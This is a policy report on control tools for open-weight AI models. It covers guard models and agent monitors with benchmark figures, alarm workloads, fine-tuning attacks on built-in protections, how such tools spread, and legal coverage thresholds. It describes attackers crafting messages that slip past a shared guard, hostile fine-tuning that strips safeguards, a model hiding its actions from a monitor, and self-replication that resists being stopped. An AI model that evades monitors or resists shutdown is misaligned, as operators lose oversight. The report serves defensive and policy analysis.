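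Some toolkits do part of the assembly. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines several checks for agents. According to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, these include an auditor that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked it, and a scanner that looks for security flaws in code the model writes. Users can also add their own checks if they can write a search pattern or a prompt, according to *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper that introduced the toolkit. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails lets an operator write rules for a chat system and run checks around it. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives different guard models a common interface, so that an operator can swap one for another without rebuilding the system (*Introducing any-guardrail*). If gpt-oss-safeguard returns an answer that any-guardrail can't interpret, the software treats the message as unacceptable by default. This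 is sensible because if it let the message through, no one would notice the failure.

Monitors for agents are newer. Liu and colleagues (2026) released the *AgentDoG* guard models, which follow an agent's whole course of action and, according to a summary of the paper, also try to diagnose why an action was unsafe. *TS-Guard*, according to Featherless's page for the model (2026), checks each use of a tool before it happens, which is more useful than an alarm afterwards if the action is a payment. inclusionAI's *SingGuard-NSFA*, another guard for agents, comes in a version small enough for a laptop.

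An operator should check who will keep a tool up to date. Llama Guard 4 dates from 2025, and *TRACE* (August 2026), a comparison of guard models, lists nothing newer in that series. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* covers only version 3, because any-guardrail deliberately leaves out version 4, which needs image-handling software that any-guardrail lacks. TS-Guard comes from a single account on a sharing site. A firm that relies on such a model for safety might find in a year that nobody is fixing it.

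### How well guard models work

A guard model can miss something harmful or raise a false alarm about something harmless. Making it stricter reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 English prompts, of which 43,393 counted as harmful and 35,938 as harmless. They work for the company Domyn, which made none of the models. For each model they give the catch rate $r$ and the precision $p$, which is the share of its alarms that were right. With $U$ harmful and $S$ harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate follows:

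$$f = r \cdot \frac{U}{S} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

For Qwen3Guard, $r$ is 0.84 and $p$ is 0.69, which makes $f$ about 0.46.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% |

(A chart in the same paper shows more false alarms for several models, but only the rates calculated here agree with the accuracy the paper reports.)

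These results look terrible, partly because of how the test was designed. All the harmless prompts came from one collection of web text that a program had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues counted anything up to 0.5 as harmless. Judging by their figures for other cut-offs, about four in five of the "harmless" prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many of the false alarms are disagreements about borderline rudeness. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard also depends on the policy it was given. The test left out cybercrime, weapons and terrorism, the harms that worry governments most.

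The ranking also depends on how Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted it as harmful, and the model ranked first. If they had counted it as safe, the model would have caught 47 per cent with about 7 per cent false alarms, and it would have ranked tenth.

Still, Qwen3Guard also did better than Llama Guard 4 in other tests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 15 guards on three groups of tests. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 8, 15 and 26 per cent of harmful items, with false alarm rates of 5 per cent or less. Llama Guard 4 missed 38, 16 and 69 per cent, with false alarm rates of 7, 24 and 5 per cent. The makers of a competing guard ran this comparison, but they had no obvious reason to favour one rival over another.

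Small guards did far better on a narrower task. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), ShieldGemma 2B and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 each blocked more than 98 per cent of harmful medical questions. ShieldGemma wrongly blocked 1.3 per cent of harmless clinical questions, and Llama Guard 6.4 per cent. ShieldGemma's catch rate can therefore be anywhere from less than half to nearly all, depending on what people send it.

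False-alarm rates vary just as much. Mozilla.ai tested guards on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.8 per cent of the first set and 12.6 per cent of the second. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives figures of 10 and 44 per cent for OpenAI's guard. In the most extreme case, reported on the page *Wild Guard*, the Allen Institute for AI's guard flagged 1.2 per cent of one set and 79 per cent of the other. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), which presents a competitor to IBM's guard, reports that an older version of IBM's guard, Granite Guardian 3.3, flagged 55 per cent of 532 items labelled safe, although the competitor's own model flagged 47 per cent of them.

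Guards that apply a written policy could suit each operator's needs, but they can make more mistakes when the policy is complicated. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations, with three policies for each, and asked which rules each conversation broke. The best performer, the large closed model GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set of rules in 54 per cent of cases when the rules were independent of one another. That fell to 35 per cent when some rules made exceptions to others, and to 13 per cent when the policy used invented concepts that the model could not have seen before. Requiring the exact set is a strict standard, and a firm may only need to know that some rule was broken. But the drop suggests that an operator should write short rules that don't refer to each other. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on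 tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model on complex risks.

Neither of the large comparisons tested how well guards check a model's answers or monitor an agent's actions. Harsh and colleagues tested them only on prompts, as did Artificial Analysis, which used 7,232 prompts and worked in partnership with Nvidia, a maker of some of the guards. The claim that AgentDoG is the best at monitoring agents' actions comes from the team that built it.

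The firm should therefore test a guard on its own messages before relying on it. If it runs 300 ordinary past emails through the guard and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate for such emails is probably below 1 per cent. This test takes an afternoon and is a better guide for the firm than any published ranking. It can't show how many harmful emails the guard would miss, because the firm has few to test with.

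### What the alarms demand of a small operator

Suppose the firm grows and its agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is lower than most of those above.

The agent then takes a harmful action once every ten days on average. The monitor catches one about every 11 days and misses one every 100 days. It also raises about 100 false alarms a day, so the employee reads roughly 1,100 false alarms for each real one. At five minutes each, checking them takes more than eight hours a day, including weekends, which is more time than the firm's only computer person has. Even with a second person, someone who has dismissed a thousand alarms in a row will probably dismiss the real one too.

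Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent would hardly help, because the firm would still get 100 false alarms. That number depends on the 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the large number of harmless actions, so the firm has to change one of those.

An operator could rank the alarms by the monitor's severity rating and read only the top ten each day. This would cut the work to 50 minutes a day, but if 80 per cent of the true alarms land in the top ten, the operator would miss the other 20 per cent. OpenAI does something similar internally, using small, fast classifiers to decide which content a slower reasoning model should examine.

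Limiting what the agent can do helps more. Suppose 9,500 of the daily actions only read records or save drafts that a person will check, and can do no serious harm. The monitor then needs to watch only the other 500, so it raises five false alarms a day and catches as much as before. If the firm also withdraws the permissions that half of those 500 actions need, and this removes half of the harmful ones, false alarms fall to two or three a day.

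| Arrangement | Alarms to read per day | Review time | One harmful action caught every | One missed every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alarm | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 11 days | 100 days |
| Read the ten highest-ranked | 10 | 50 minutes | 14 days | 36 days |
| Monitor only the 500 risky actions | 5 | 25 minutes | 11 days | 100 days |
| Also withdraw half of the risky permissions | 2 to 3 | About 13 minutes | 22 days | 200 days |

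The monitor catches fewer attempts in the last row because the agent makes fewer. A firm that judged its tools by the number of catches would wrongly think it had made things worse.

If the agent keeps working while an alarm waits for review, the employee may not learn of the harm until hours after it happened. The firm can instead hold every flagged action until someone has looked at it. Holding three actions a day is easy, but holding 100 would annoy a hundred customers, so human approval is practical only if the firm keeps the number of alarms low.

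The assumption that the monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions is the most fragile, because it treats those actions as accidents. A stranger who can try many versions of an attack, or a model that hides what it is doing, will look for actions the monitor misses. Permissions don't have this weakness, because an agent without access to the bank account can't empty it, however well it hides.

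### Tools beside the weights and protections inside them

Even if a developer shipped all seven parts with its model, an operator could discard them in minutes. The guard is a separate program, and the main model's weights work just as well without it. Other software passes each message to the guard and acts on its answer, and the operator can delete the line of code that does this. A developer might write its software so that it does not start without the guard, but the operator can edit that software or load the weights into a different program. Casper and colleagues regard such tools as valuable to release with open models but trivial to disable.

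Protections trained into the weights have no such line to delete, and careless operators get them without doing anything. The advantage is smaller against a determined person, even with the most durable protection so far, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a method that did this for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training, though it also threw out many harmless documents. The resulting models resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But that much fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it isn't clear how much harder it is for an attacker to obtain suitable training data. Results also vary with the details, and one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

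People can get around filtering without fine-tuning the model. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues discuss, a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when somebody gave it a textbook or a paper containing the answer. Agents that search the web can find such documents themselves. Nobody had directly tested how much worse they would do than a model that already understood the subject, so it's hard to know how much filtering still helps once a model has a search engine.

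An operator can't easily look up how durable a particular model's protections are. In a March 2026 publication, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's built-in protections by accident, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard tests often miss this. If the email firm fine-tunes its model on past correspondence, the model may become more willing to help a fraudster, and the firm could not tell from the quality of the replies. Fine-tuning the model does not affect a separate guard model, so a guard model matters more for a firm that customises its model than for one that runs it unmodified.

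Filtering also does little to prevent loss of control. A model trained on no text about pathogens can still delete the wrong files or refund every customer twice. For such harms, the operator has to rely on permissions, isolation and the other controls outside the model.

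## Getting the tools to operators and into use

Careless operators mostly run whatever comes with the software they already have, so how a control tool reaches them probably matters about as much as how well it works.

### Five routes

| Route | Whom it reaches | Who pays for upkeep | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ships it with the weights | People who download the original model | The developer | Derivative models leave it out, and updates stop when the developer turns to its next model |
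| Software that runs models switches it on by default | Everyone who uses that software, whatever model they chose | The company or volunteers behind the software | Users switch it off because it slows the model, and one flaw affects them all |
| A host or cloud marketplace offers it | Customers who rent a ready-made service | The host, out of its fees | Copies that run elsewhere escape it |
| An agent framework includes it | Operators who build agents | The company or volunteers behind the framework | Operators disable approval requests or stay on an old version |
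| A government institute or non-profit publishes it | Operators who look for it | Taxpayers or donors | Few people hear of it, or the funding ends |

A developer is well placed to ship tools because it can test them with its own model before anyone else has the weights. But developers' general record on safeguards is not encouraging. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most popular open models of 2025. Developers described some selection of the training data for six of them, in a few cases in only one to three sentences, and mentioned training against tampering for none. These protections are inside the weights, so the finding is only indirect evidence about tools. Still, a company that documents its data selection so briefly seems unlikely to maintain a monitor for years. Several large developers do publish guard models, but as separate downloads that an operator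 has to find and connect.

Control tools built into the software that runs models could reach many more careless operators, including hobbyists and people who use derivative models. The main obstacle is computing power. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models need a graphics card to work at a usable speed, because a check takes seconds on an ordinary processor. The paper tries to solve this by training much smaller classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3. Logging and restricted internet access need almost no computing power, so the makers of the software could switch those on first.

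An agent framework is the software that connects a model to email, files and other programs. Each action passes through the framework before it happens, so it is the natural place for spending limits, approval requests and most other protections against loss of control. But an operator who finds the requests tiresome can usually turn them off.

A cloud marketplace can sell a model with a guard already connected, so a small firm that rents the service has nothing to set up. A site that only stores weights has less influence, because it can display a guard on the model's page but can't make anyone run it. Casper and colleagues note that hosts such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, so checking every upload for suitable tools would be hard for them.

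Tools published on their own, outside hosting services and frameworks, can be quite complete. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a free guard model and a platform that a firm can run on its own servers. It covers 119 languages and dialects, and an administrator can set its sensitivity to high, medium or low. But the firm still has to learn that it exists. An institute or non-profit can remove the need for firms to find a tool themselves by maintaining it and persuading hosts and framework makers to build it in, which is roughly how encryption spread to small websites.

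### How many operators use the tools

The best evidence of adoption would be a survey of which controls firms running open models have switched on, or an audit of agents already in use. A short search found no published figures of either kind, though some may exist. Without such figures, any estimate of current use is a guess.

The ratio of a guard model's monthly downloads to those of the model it is meant to protect, such as gpt-oss-120b, would be hard to interpret as a measure of use. A firm's servers may download the same model every time they restart, so one operator can account for thousands of downloads. Another firm may download a guard once and copy it to a hundred machines. One guard can also protect several models, and many people download a guard, try it briefly and never connect it to anything.

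Researchers are developing better ways to trace the models themselves. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's family tree from its weights alone, and watermarks that developers build into the weights to make copies recognisable. These techniques could show how far a model has spread, but not whether a guard is running beside it.

Download counts suggest that operators switch to new models quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Even an excellent guard may therefore lose many of its users within about a year if it works with only one model.

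### Free certificates for websites

Web encryption is the closest well-measured case of a protection that became free and automatic. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. To offer it, a website needs a certificate, a signed file that lets browsers check that they have reached the real site. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that in 2015 the five largest suppliers charged an average of $178 for a one-year, single-site certificate. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and about a fifth of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

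Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates, which software on a website's server can request, install and renew automatically. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage this automation, since few administrators would be willing to renew them by hand every quarter.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads over HTTPS, worldwide | 39% at launch | Over 80% in 2019 |
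| Growth in that share, in the Firefox browser | About 1 point every four months | About 1 point a month |
| Long-popular sites without HTTPS | 44% in 2015 | 14% in January 2019 |

The first row comes from the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2019), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt. ISRG's later post, *10 years*, gives a lower starting point of under 30 per cent and says that the world figure has stayed at around 80 per cent since about 2020. The growth rates are from Helme's *The encrypted web is coming*, and the last row is calculated from Aas and colleagues' counts for about 141,000 sites.

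If the share of encrypted page loads had kept growing at its old rate, it would have risen by 12 points in the four years after launch, to 51 per cent. It passed 80 per cent, so something other than the existing trend added about 30 points.

Let's Encrypt was only part of the reason web encryption spread. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, lists several other pressures from the same years. Google's search engine slightly favoured encrypted sites, and the White House told federal agencies to encrypt their websites. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began to warn people about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. ISRG (2025) also concedes in its annual report that it can't claim all the credit.

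Let's Encrypt directly secured only a small share of the traffic. In early 2019, its certificates protected 3.6 per cent of the new secure connections made by people testing Firefox's beta version. Among the 141,000 long-popular sites, the number with HTTPS rose by about 42,000, but only about 30,000 used Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues report that three-quarters of those had previously had a certificate from another provider. Most of the rise in encrypted browsing must have come from large sites that could afford to pay.

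The effect on small sites is more convincing. Felt and colleagues found that most of them did not support HTTPS in February 2017, and many used hosting companies that offered no way to turn it on. Around 200 hosting companies later built Let's Encrypt into their services. By January 2019 its valid certificates covered 155 million site names, and most sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS. These sites are the relevant comparison for a policymaker interested in careless operators, because their owners had neither money nor much interest in HTTPS.

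Very few of those owners installed anything. In the winter of 2018–19, half of the internet addresses that requested certificates used Certbot, a stand-alone program for administrators, but their certificates covered only 11 per cent of site names. Another 3 per cent of the addresses used cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies provide to their customers, and their certificates covered 49 per cent of the names. A count of people who had installed a tool would have missed most of the protected sites.

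Defaults in the server software also worked well where they existed. Nearly every site that ran on the web server Caddy had HTTPS, because Caddy obtains certificates automatically, but few sites ran on Caddy. Apache, the most common server, had a module that did much the same, but hardly anyone used it. This suggests that, for control tools, persuading one popular agent framework to change its default is better than publishing another optional add-on.

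Let's Encrypt also worked with every major browser from the start, because an established certificate authority vouched for its certificates. A rival scheme called DANE, published three years earlier, required both browsers and websites to change. Neither had a reason to go first, and almost nobody adopted it. An operator can put a guard in front of an existing model without waiting for anyone else, but a safety feature that works only after developers, hosts and frameworks have all adopted a new standard would face the same problem as DANE.

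### Where the comparison breaks

When a website's certificate is missing or out of date, the visitor's browser can display a warning that drives customers away. Anybody can also scan the web and count the sites without one. No comparable check exists for a privately run model. A customer who receives an email from an AI agent can't tell whether the agent has a guard or whether anyone keeps its logs, so an operator who switches all the controls off loses no business. Free control tools would therefore have to spread without the help that free certificates got from browsers, which steadily made it more awkward for sites to go without one.

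Certificates are also less trouble to keep running than guards. Once software renews them, a site's owner has almost nothing to do, whereas a guard uses computing power and blocks some honest customers by mistake. Many operators would remove a guard after a few false alarms but would never bother to remove a certificate.

Upkeep is likely to cost more as well. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018, when it had just over a dozen staff, and 83 per cent of its funding came from corporate sponsors. Its costs stayed fairly stable while the number of certificates grew enormously, because certificates are all much alike. A guard model, by contrast, needs new training data as people invent new attacks, and new tests as new models appear. Without a lasting source of money for this work, a free tool would gradually stop working even though it still appeared to be running.

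Even Let's Encrypt has had flaws that affected many users. In early 2018 a researcher found that one of its methods for checking who controls a site could let an attacker get a certificate for someone else's site. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately. In January 2022 it had to revoke about two million certificates after another error, and it has since helped to create a standard way of telling software to renew early. It could act quickly because it issues every certificate from its own servers. But when a guard model runs on thousands of private machines, a flaw in it remains on each machine until the operator updates it. In the meantime an attacker can download the same guard, take as long as they need to find a message that gets past it, and then use that message against every operator still running it.

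Automatic updates would shorten that period, but they would also give whoever controls them access to every operator's machine. Some firms run open models to avoid depending on an outside company. A signed update that the firm can inspect and postpone seems a reasonable compromise, although careless operators will postpone it indefinitely unless installation is the default.

### Which number matters most

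How much difference could wide distribution make? Suppose that accidents by careless operators cause a share $s$ of all expected harm from open models. A share $r$ of those operators run the tools, and the tools prevent a share $e$ of their accidents. If the operators who run the tools are otherwise like those who don't, then

$$\text{fall in total harm} = s \times r \times e$$

With invented values of 30, 60 and 80 per cent, careless operators' accidents fall by 48 per cent and total harm by about 14 per cent.

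| Assumption | Fall in careless operators' accidents | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 48% | 14% |
| Tools prevent 90% of accidents | 54% | 16% |
| Tools reach 90% of careless operators | 72% | 22% |
| Perfect tools that reach everyone | 100% | 30% |
| Careless accidents are 10% of all harm | 48% | 5% |
| Careless accidents are 50% of all harm | 48% | 24% |

The three numbers are multiplied together, so raising any one of them by a tenth of its value has the same effect, but some have more room to rise than others. A team whose tool already prevents 80 per cent of accidents can gain little by improving it but quite a lot by getting it to more people. So reach matters most to the people who build and distribute tools.

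Whether tools are enough depends mainly on $s$, because the total reduction cannot exceed it, however good the tools are. If most of the expected harm comes from people who want to cause it, most of the danger will remain even if every framework includes excellent free tools. Estimating $s$ is very hard, because it requires judging the likelihood of rare catastrophes as well as everyday accidents.

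It is easy to overestimate $r$. It should count only operators who have the tools running, so if 60 per cent receive them and a quarter of those switch them off, $r$ is 45 per cent and total harm falls by 11 per cent. Operators also differ in how much harm they can do. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) observed that most web visits were encrypted even though only a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS, because a few sites receive so much of the traffic. Control tools might instead cover a smaller share of accidents than of operators, because the operators who accept a free tool may be the less reckless ones. If that 60 per cent cause only 40 per cent of the accidents, total harm falls by just under 10 per cent.

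### Could free tools make operators more reckless?

An operator who feels protected may take more risks. The email firm from earlier might let its agent issue refunds of any size because a monitor is watching, or might use an agent for work it would otherwise have given to a person. If this extra risk-taking multiplies the number of accidents its agents would have without tools by $k$, the firm has $k(1-e)$ times as many accidents as before. The tools do more harm than good once $k$ exceeds $1/(1-e)$.

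For a tool that prevents 80 per cent of accidents, the break-even value of $k$ is 5, meaning that an operator would have to become five times as reckless to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely for most firms. For a tool that prevents 30 per cent, the break-even value is only about 1.4. If such a tool reached 60 per cent of careless operators and led them to take twice the risk, careless accidents would rise by 24 per cent and total harm by about 7 per cent. Tools this weak are quite possible. Llama Guard 4 caught only a third of harmful prompts in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, although catching prompts is not the same as preventing accidents.

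So the worry is serious for mediocre tools and much less serious for good ones. It is also more serious for guards than for narrow permissions, because an operator can't keep an agent's permissions narrow while giving it new powers.

The web offers some evidence that people misread safety signals. Browsers used to show a padlock on encrypted sites, and Aas and colleagues warn that users might take such a symbol as approval of the site's contents, when it only meant that the connection was secure. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had HTTPS by 2018, and many used certificates from Let's Encrypt. This supports the first half of the objection better than the second, because it doesn't show that encryption made visitors more careless or that the owners of honest sites took greater risks.

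Browser makers responded by dropping the reassuring symbol and marking unencrypted sites as insecure. Makers of control tools could do the same. A framework might show nothing when its monitor is running and a plain warning when the monitor is off or out of date. It could also list what the monitor does not check when an operator grants the agent a new power.

A framework's developers could fairly easily test whether operators loosen their agents' permissions after installing a guard. With users' consent, they could record permissions before and after installation and compare them with those of similar users not yet offered the guard. Until someone does this, a distributor could reduce the danger by shipping the guard with narrow default permissions, so that operators would have to change a setting to take more risk.

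Developers can become complacent too, and might cite the tools they ship as a reason to release a more dangerous model than they otherwise would. That argument has some merit for accidents but almost none for deliberate misuse.

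## Deciding which models a law should cover

Free tools can do little to stop people who want to cause harm, so policymakers worried about deliberate misuse have to consider a law. That law needs a coverage threshold, the test that decides whether it applies to a particular model. Setting the threshold too low burdens developers of harmless models with paperwork, while setting it too high exempts dangerous models that nobody can recall once they are released.

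California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can know before training a model that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria help make a threshold workable, but a threshold should also pick out the dangerous models, and simple tests are worst at this. A company's revenue is easy to look up but doesn't indicate whether its model can plan an attack. Testing for that ability is slow and open to dispute, and nobody can do it until the model exists.

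### Six candidate tests

| Test | How to measure it | Dangerous models it leaves out | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count or estimate the operations used in training | Efficiently trained models | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Parameter count | Read it from the weights | Small models with long training | Use fewer parameters and more training text |
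| Benchmark rank | Compare scores on a public index | Any dangerous model below the cut-off | Release just after a stronger rival |
| Tested dangerous capability | Give the model hacking or biology tasks | Models with abilities that nobody tested or knew how to bring out | Test carelessly, or before training is complete |
| Developer's revenue | Read the company's accounts | Strong models from small firms and laboratories | Earn little from the model |
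| Comparison with the best open model | Run the same tests on both | Models that each add only a little | Wait for somebody else to release a similar model |

Most legislatures that have acted use training compute, which developers can predict before they start. Outsiders usually have to estimate it. A common rule is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, so $N$ can be far below the advertised size. The rule also leaves out later stages of training, which can be substantial.

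In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, and the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original bill, on the State Senate's website, defined distillation so that the law could cover such models, but the final law doesn't mention distillation.

Parameter count is the easiest criterion to check for an open model, because anyone can download the weights and count them, but it is a crude guide to danger. Özcan and colleagues regard size as a useful but imperfect proxy for ability. They found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A size limit could at least separate the largest models from the smallest.

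Revenue is an especially poor test for open models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it. A start-up with rich investors or a state-funded laboratory could release one of the strongest models in the world and stay under any revenue limit. Spending on training would be a better measure of resources, but the same sum buys more computation as computing gets cheaper. One hundred million dollars pays for $10^{26}$ operations when a dollar buys $10^{18}$, and for twice as many once a dollar buys $2 \times 10^{18}$.

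The most direct way to write marginal risk into law is to compare a model with the best open model. But the developer with the fewest restrictions then sets the baseline for everyone else. If a company outside the law's reach publishes a dangerous model, the law would allow every developer it covers to publish an equally dangerous one.

California's law avoids part of this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as that source, but not a model that a rival released earlier.

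### The thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). According to the European Commission's summary of its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the guidelines themselves (European Commission, 2025), the Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, a category for dangers specific to the most advanced models.

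That presumption can be wrong, and the Act allows for this. Under the European Union's *Art 51*, classification ultimately depends on whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can designate a model below the compute line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a model above the line can contest the presumption, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

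In the United States, California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold, without that flexibility. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They apply some duties to every developer of such a model and heavier ones to a "large" developer, meaning one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Model test | Further test for heavier duties | Status on 4 December 2026 |
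|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP by presumption, or by designation | None | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

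The definitions are nearly identical because the later laws copied California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds an exemption for the state's universities when they do academic research, so a university could in principle train and publish a very large model without being covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same tests when it passed its first chamber, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the final law kept them. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

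None of the three definitions exempts open models. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, as an open release does. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets the laws as covering any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use.

Earlier drafts were broader in some ways. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised SB 53's revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope. New York's original test combined $10^{26}$ operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Because a model had to meet both conditions,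 the law would gradually have excluded larger models as computing became cheaper. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, uses the same two figures but requires a model to meet only one, so cheaper computing would not have that effect.

### Which models count as open

The EU exempts some open-source models from part of the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions: the developer must use a free and open-source licence, must not monetise the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption ends when a model reaches the systemic-risk category. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models in that category also face the additional duties.

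An open-weight model doesn't automatically qualify. Meta's Llama licence would probably fail the first condition because it restricts use by large companies and forbids certain purposes. But a developer doesn't have to publish its training data in full, as stricter definitions of open source may require. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) argues that the Act never defines open-source AI systems precisely and so encourages developers to build "openish" ones that are only just open enough to claim the legal benefit.

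A theoretical paper, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), supports this worry. It describes a game between a developer, who chooses how open to make a model on a scale from 0 to 1, and a specialist firm, which may then adapt the model. A regulator sets a threshold, $\theta$, and a developer whose model is less open than $\theta$ pays a penalty, $p$. In practice, $p$ would be the cost of the duties that open-source developers are exempt from.

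The developer compares two plans. Staying closed brings in a share $\delta$ of the revenue but incurs the penalty and the cost of running the model for customers, $c$ per unit of revenue. Opening the model to exactly $\theta$ avoids the penalty and some of the running costs, and earns a reputation worth $\epsilon$ per unit of performance. It also means giving up some revenue and paying to prepare the release. If the specialist firm adds little to the model's performance, $\alpha$, the result in the paper simplifies, and opening pays when

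$$p > \theta\,\alpha\,(1 + \delta - \epsilon - c)$$

One of the paper's charts uses $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $c = 0.01$. With those values, and with $\theta$ and $\delta$ both set at 0.5 for illustration, the penalty must exceed 0.67 for a model with performance 1 and 3.35 for a model with performance 5. (The units are arbitrary.) The same penalty can therefore persuade the developer of a weak model to open it, while the developer of a strong model pays the penalty and keeps the model closed.

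The effect of the rule depends on how good the model was at the start. With a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off, because the specialist improves the model and they share the extra revenue. With a strong model, the specialist gains at the developer's expense. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and both firms lose. If the threshold and penalty are both extreme, the developer withdraws the model.

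In the paper, a developer who complies stops exactly at $\theta$, which is a mathematical version of Kazeeva's "openish" model. When the EU's exemption ends, a developer whose model poses systemic risk faces the extra duties whether or not it publishes the weights, so in the game $p$ appears in both plans and cancels out. Those duties would then neither reward nor discourage openness for the most powerful models. That seems reasonable if the duties are equally hard to meet either way, but some may be much harder to meet for an open model.

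Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but acknowledge that a regulator would also have to weigh safety. Their results are about incentives and can't show where a legal threshold should be.

### Abilities that appear after release

If a closed model gains a dangerous capability, its developer can assess it again, but thousands of people may be changing an open model at once by fine-tuning it, connecting it to better tools or giving it longer to reason. Better surrounding software can improve a model without further training, so a test based on training compute wouldn't detect the improvement.

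Two commenters below the 2025 LessWrong post disagreed about how to set a threshold that addresses this. One wanted to base it on capability. He thought the only sensible policy was to avoid open models that can do AI research unsupervised, and he proposed stopping before "full" autonomous replication and adaptation, which is a model's ability to copy itself to new machines, obtain the resources to keep running and adjust when people try to stop it.

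The other thought such a line insufficient, and pointed to Llama 3 405B, which people could turn into a reasoning model only after its release. He concluded that a threshold should use training compute and perplexity, since what people can bring out of a model will change but its release is immediately irreversible. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each of $n$ tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is

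$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A lower figure means better prediction, and so perhaps more knowledge that later methods could draw out.

The first commenter replied that policymakers would never adopt perplexity as a criterion. He was more open to training compute but asked how anyone could ban Llama 3, which was already public. The remaining option was his capability threshold, with the hope that enough time would pass between a model crossing it and a takeover.

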